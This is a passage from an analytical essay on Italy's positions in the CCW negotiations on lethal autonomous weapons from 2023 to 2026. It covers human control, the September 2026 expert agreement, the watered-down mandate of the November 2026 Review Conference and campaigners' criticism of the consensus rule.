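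Italy also worried that the definition could be read as covering automatic systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Armies and navies have long used these systems, which often fire too fast for a person to approve each shot. In September 2025 Italy asked the group to delete a reference to damaging or destroying objects, but by March 2026 it had dropped its objection. In *Section I* (2026), the mission called the wording on objects a balanced compromise and proposed leaving the exclusion of particular weapons to later negotiations. This made agreement easier in the expert group but postponed an argument that could decide how much a treaty covers.

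### Human control, and the worry about research

In March 2026 the experts went through the draft section by section. In the mission's *Section III* (2026), Italy called the paragraph on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" "of utmost importance". It also backed requiring a human to step in whenever a weapon's mission changes significantly. Italy said this would limit systems that keep learning after activation and rewrite their own instructions.

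Elsewhere in the draft, Italy gave way on human control. In the mission's *Section II* (2026), Italy said it understood why the chair had taken the phrase out of the section on humanitarian law. Its replacement was the Martens Clause, which Vignarca had cited in Rome and which says that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience apply even in cases the convention doesn't cover. Italy also accepted the removal of the phrase from the paragraph on legal reviews of new weapons, according to the mission's *Section IV* (2026). These concessions seem fairly harmless as long as the main paragraph survives, since a rule doesn't need repeating to be binding, but they make the requirement for human control depend on that one paragraph.

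Italy was more cautious about limiting what states may build. It objected that the wording on manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and use in training was unclear and could "to a certain extent, constrain technological research". It also wanted the text to acknowledge that nobody can always anticipate all of a weapon's effects. Vignarca had said at Sapienza that engineers may invent whatever they like if a person keeps meaningful control, so he too leaves plenty of room for research. But a ban on using a weapon is much weaker if states can make and store it, and the landmine treaty that Vignarca cites as a model prohibits production and stockpiling as well as use.

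Italy's position is far from that of real opponents such as Israel. In its submission to the Secretary-General's 2024 report, Israel wrote that international law contains no requirement of human control over weapons and that such control "is not an end in and of itself". Italy wants to write that requirement into law and argues mostly about its wording.

### Why Italy prefers the CCW

Italy has favoured the CCW as the forum for these talks every year. In its 2024 submission, Italy called the CCW "by far the most suitable forum" because its members include the main developers of military AI and it brings diplomats, lawyers and soldiers together. Italy repeated this judgement in 2025 in its *National report regarding UNGA Resolution 79/239*, which concerns military AI more broadly.

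Vignarca sees the same membership as the problem. Italy's argument is strong if those governments might eventually accept a real limit, because the limit would bind the armies that matter most. If they won't, their presence is mainly a reason to expect the talks to produce nothing.

Italy wants a binding text, and in both documents it says the instrument should eventually become an additional protocol to the CCW. Its mission's *Italy’s Participation in the Second 2025 Session* (2025) still puts work towards a protocol "at the core of Italy's position". Italy has also endorsed several voluntary texts, including a declaration on human control over AI-enabled weapons adopted in Paris in February 2025. It kept asking for the protocol after signing, which suggests that it does not see such declarations as a substitute for a treaty.

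### The statement of 42 states

On 5 September 2025, the last day of that month's session, Brazil read out a statement for 39 CCW parties and three observer states. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists Italy among them. The signatories said the experts' draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW".

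This statement is better evidence of Italy's position than any of the General Assembly votes, because a state could vote for the resolutions and still oppose a treaty, as the United States did in 2023, but could hardly sign the statement and oppose one. France also signed, although it had been one of the five states that refused negotiations in 2018. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined on 12 November, bringing the total to 46, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025).

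Forty-six governments signed, far fewer than the 164, but support for a treaty is probably broader. The Philippines and Sri Lanka did not sign, though they sponsored all three General Assembly resolutions. Some governments may not have signed because they wanted a stronger draft or objected to the words "within the CCW".

Vignarca also disagrees with Italy over those three words. Italy promised to negotiate in the CCW, where other countries could stop negotiations from starting. His coalition welcomed the statement, but argued that getting a binding treaty was "ultimately more important than the forum". It had a new reason to complain about the CCW, whose annual meeting that November shrank to half an hour of administrative decisions after the parties struggled to find a country willing to chair it.

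### The Senate meeting of January 2026

Two months later, campaigners met at the Italian Senate to press the government to take an active part in stopping autonomous weapons. According to Archivio Disarmo, Vignarca called there for rules that would ensure human control. In the remarks it quotes, he gave no verdict on Italy's conduct since 2023 and neither repeated nor withdrew his earlier "bravo".

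By then Italy had already said it was ready to negotiate, but the campaigners had a fair point in asking it to be "active" if they wanted it to start something itself, as Canada had done on mines and Norway on cluster munitions. The Italian mission often points out that Italy has taken part in the debate since 2013, and in 2025 Italy presented a working paper on the human element with several other states. But others had led, with Austria tabling the resolutions, Brazil reading out the joint statement and a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chairing the expert group. Italy had joined two of these efforts and then stopped sponsoring the resolutions.

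### The agreement of 4 September 2026

The experts' last session opened on 31 August 2026. Italy restated its support for a framework of prohibitions and regulations, with the human element at the centre (Italy's mission, *Italy’s Participation in the Opening of the Second 2026 Session*, 2026). In den Bosch had warned in March that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, 2026).

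The group reached consensus during the night of Friday 4 September, after what Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament called intense negotiations. The agreed elements concern how to define lethal autonomous weapons and how states may use them. Their final wording may differ from the earlier drafts, because on the last night of a consensus negotiation delegations typically drop whatever one of them can't accept. The elements may therefore not include everything Italy had supported in March.

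Agreeing on the elements did not commit any government to negotiating a treaty. A government could accept them all and still insist on a voluntary declaration. Italy's mission wrote only of a "possible" instrument, but it welcomed the result as proof that multilateral dialogue can produce something even when governments are badly divided. Stop Killer Robots titled its report on the session *Nothing less than negotiations*.

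Russia, the United States and Israel did not block the agreement. That was good news for Italy, which had said in 2025 that it was "fully committed" to consensus on the elements by the end of the mandate. In its statements until then, Italy had not said what it would do if the same states accepted the elements and then refused to negotiate.

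## The November 2026 Review Conference as a test of his argument

Eleven weeks later, states did refuse to negotiate. The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026 and was due to close that Friday, but delegates argued over the wording of the new mandate until after four on Saturday morning. The 128 parties then agreed to spend two more years writing an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

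### What most states wanted

Support for treaty talks had grown quickly from the 46 states behind Brazil's joint statement. By 4 September 2026, more than 70 states backed negotiations on the basis of the experts' work, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count midway through the Review Conference. A Reuters report by Farge (2026), *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, puts the figure at around 100. Haski describes these states as countries that wanted a ban, which is a little loose because a binding instrument could prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, as Italy proposes.

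The supporters disagreed about how fast to move, and the United States wanted a different kind of text. The table is based on the comparison in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the adopted final document and the working papers.

| Proposal | What the expert group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 4 November | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
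| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, 13 November | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

The American paper argued that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it at once, without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is fair, but governments can also ignore a non-binding text. The seven states answered that negotiators should settle the remaining questions during the talks instead of discussing them all again first.

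### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The fullest account of the week is Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold plainly wants a treaty, and some of the detail comes from what delegates said in the hallways, but Reuters also reported that diplomats spent hours on a few words.

Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, and the parties never adopted one or any rules of procedure. They had to cancel some formal meetings. Most states supported the proposal for a protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. One suggested alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the wording of the 2023 mandate. That change would have sent the experts back to the task they had just finished.

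On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". Hardly anyone seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states attach protocols. Overnight the treaty's supporters made further concessions. They accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first with a presumption that it would become a protocol and then without one. At about two in the morning the draft called for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia still refused, reportedly because of both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions had gone.

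The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. That may have been a tactic, but it hardly matters under the consensus rule, because a delegation without instructions can block a text just as well as one ordered to refuse.

### Who blocked the treaty talks

Løvold and Cavalli name Russia and the United States as the blockers. Reuters, Haski and The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* add Israel. These accounts are consistent if one distinguishes opposing a treaty from stopping a particular draft. All three governments opposed binding rules. Russia stopped the two o'clock draft, and the United States had helped weaken the earlier ones. The Swissinfo report excerpted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also names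 the United States among those that opposed a negotiating mandate. None of these accounts describes Israel objecting to specific wording during the final night.

Israel may not have needed to object. Haski makes this point about China, which he considers just as reluctant to accept limits but able to protect its image in the global south while Moscow and Washington did the blocking. The number of open objectors therefore does not reliably show how many governments would have objected if Russia had given way. It is also unclear whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock draft.

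### What the new mandate allows

The expert group must now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. According to 日本時事新聞, the experts will consider how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, what would help states follow it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. Their 2028 report will also recommend a legal form for the text, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

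This could still lead to a treaty. A mandate to negotiate a protocol would not have removed Russia's veto over the final text, but the parties would have agreed beforehand that the aim was a treaty. Because they did not, an opponent can insist on a voluntary declaration in 2028 without going back on anything it accepted in 2026.

The elements agreed in September, which the conference endorsed, also give the experts limited material to build on. The ICRC pointed out in a working paper that they mostly confirm general principles of humanitarian law and contain no agreed prohibitions. The group will first meet on 1 March 2027 and will have only 20 days of meetings before it reports.

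### Italy in Geneva and in Rome

Italy seems to have been among the more ambitious states. Cavalli reports in La Notizia that the Network cited a provisional count by Stop Killer Robots of more than 95 states ready for a treaty. The count put Italy among those that wanted binding talks to finish within a year, though Italy was also open to mixed instruments. Løvold says only about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Italy was not one of the seven that proposed it, but backing it would go well beyond the 2025 joint statement.

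This evidence is third-hand, and Italy does not appear to have published its own statement to the conference. The closest equivalent is an account of the preparatory meeting of 7 to 9 September. *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2026), by Italy's Permanent Delegation in Geneva, reports that Ambassador Marchegiani reaffirmed the "central and fundamental importance" of the convention. The delegation also wrote of ensuring "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase, but did not mention a treaty or a deadline.

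Italy's openness to mixed instruments would have made it easy to accept most of the drafts that appeared on Friday night. It also makes it harder to tell how firmly Italy held out for binding rules. The last cut should have been harder for Italy to accept, though, because it removed "prohibitions and restrictions", which is more or less Italy's own two-tier approach. Italy let the weaker text pass, as did every other party.

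Cavalli accuses the government of taking a different position in Rome than in Geneva. Article 5 of Senate bill 2028, a defence bill that the government presented on 10 September 2026, covers uncrewed military aircraft and ships. The Senate's research service describes the aircraft as under "remote or autonomous" control, and says the ships are under a naval officer's authority even when they operate autonomously. Three opposition senators from the Greens and Left Alliance have proposed amendments to exclude weapons that select and strike targets without meaningful human control, and to require a two-thirds committee vote for each new purchase programme. The charge of inconsistency comes from the newspaper, and neither Vignarca nor the Network seems to have made it. It is only partly convincing, since a ship can steer itself without choosing targets, and Italy's position in Geneva would allow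 many autonomous systems anyway. But if the government is sincere in Geneva, it would give up little by accepting the amendment on human control.

### "Watered down" or a step forward

The Network called the new mandate *annacquato* (watered down). No comment on the conference under Vignarca's own name has turned up from the two weeks after it, so this criticism should be attributed to the Network. It is consistent with his 2023 complaint, but it is little guide to how he would judge Italy, which had argued unsuccessfully for a treaty.

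Ticinonews' *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called the same result a significant step forward for humanitarian disarmament. The ministry conceded that most states had wanted a binding instrument and that the consensus rule had made this impossible. It said the main work, writing the text, was still to come. A Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, had chaired the conference, so the ministry was partly assessing its own diplomat's work.

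The two sides mostly agree on the facts but judge the result against different standards. In 2023 the parties asked the experts for elements of an instrument, and now they have asked for the instrument itself, which is progress, if slow. Compared with the protocol that most states wanted, the mandate is certainly watered down. Løvold's conclusion that Russia and the United States got what they wanted is a little too strong for the United States, which had asked for a non-binding text and a five-year mandate running to 2031. It got neither, though it kept the veto and the ten days a year. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

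The ICRC called the conference a missed opportunity, but also thought that the many governments speaking up for negotiations had sent a strong signal. The comparison with what the majority wanted matters more for Vignarca's argument, because his complaint was about what a few states can do to everyone else.

### The 2023 argument after Geneva

He was right about the consensus rule. If all 98 states in the campaign's count were parties to the CCW, about three quarters of the members wanted a binding instrument, yet they made nearly all the concessions on the final night. His description fits November 2026 better than it fitted much of the decade he was talking about, because this time a clear majority wanted a treaty and a few governments stopped talks from even starting.

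His expectation that majority voting in New York would stop the blockers has held up less well. The Network shared his hope in a 2023 statement carried by Atlas of Wars, which said the vote paved the way for negotiating a new norm. Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news* confirms that the First Committee adopted a fourth resolution on 29 October 2026. The resolution passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, and called on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained. Three weeks later, the opponents used the consensus rule in Geneva to block the move to negotiations.

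In Vignarca's defence, states have not really tried the route he described. They have used the majority in New York to urge the CCW to act, but never to open treaty talks of their own. Four resolutions show that such votes don't stop a determined state from blocking progress in Geneva, but not what would happen if the Assembly ran the negotiations itself.

A harder problem for him is deciding when the Geneva talks have failed. His condition for leaving was that they produce nothing, but the CCW keeps producing something, and a modest new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait. This happened after the previous Review Conference, in 2021. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails but hope emerges* accused the United States, Russia and others of using consensus to hold the majority hostage, and expressed hope for treaty negotiations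 in 2022. Amnesty International called on committed states to lead an external process like those on landmines and cluster munitions. None did, and in 2026 campaigners were again asking the CCW for a negotiating mandate.

### A vote inside the CCW

The parties could in theory stop treating consensus as compulsory and put a mandate to a vote, but they would probably first have to fight over the rules of procedure, which they could not even adopt in November. Winning the vote would also have limited effect, because the objectors could stay out of the protocol. Even the ban on blinding lasers has only 111 of a possible 128 parties. A protocol adopted over Russian and American objections would be much like a treaty made outside the CCW.

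Neither Italy nor the campaigners seem to have proposed forcing a vote. Campaigners object to the consensus rule, but their main alternative is to leave the forum. Italy has committed to working by consensus, and it prefers the CCW mainly because military powers are members. A forced vote could drive those powers away.

### A mandate from the General Assembly

A General Assembly resolution could open negotiations under the Assembly's own rules, as one did for the nuclear ban. The 98 states counted in Geneva would be enough to pass it, since they are more than half of the UN's members. But they supported a binding instrument at a CCW conference, and some would not vote to move the subject to New York. The next regular chance is the First Committee's session in autumn 2027, when opponents can argue that the experts still have a year left.

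This comes closest to what Vignarca praised in 2023 and to his coalition's demand for a forum that nobody can block. Italy has never said that it would vote against such a mandate. But all its statements on the CCW, including Marchegiani's in September, suggest that it would at least try to avoid one before 2028.

### A conference of willing states

One government could also invite others to negotiate, as Canada and Norway did. This wouldn't require a vote, but the host would need money, diplomats and patience. The seven governments that wrote the one-year proposal are the obvious candidates, though none appears to have offered. They could start while the expert group continues its work in Geneva, because the new mandate doesn't prevent it.

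Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had asked for talks among willing states, and its August briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), also asked for a negotiating mandate from the CCW. Løvold now writes that states serious about protecting people will have to look elsewhere, and Reuters found some observers and former military officials who think states should be ready to consider doing so. The ICRC (2026) asked for a new CCW protocol before the conference and afterwards urged states to agree a treaty quickly.

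Governments also have a reason to hesitate. 日本時事新聞 argues that a treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. Italian officials could make a similar argument about Russia. Italy joined both earlier treaties of this kind, but it has not said whether it would attend a conference on autonomous weapons.
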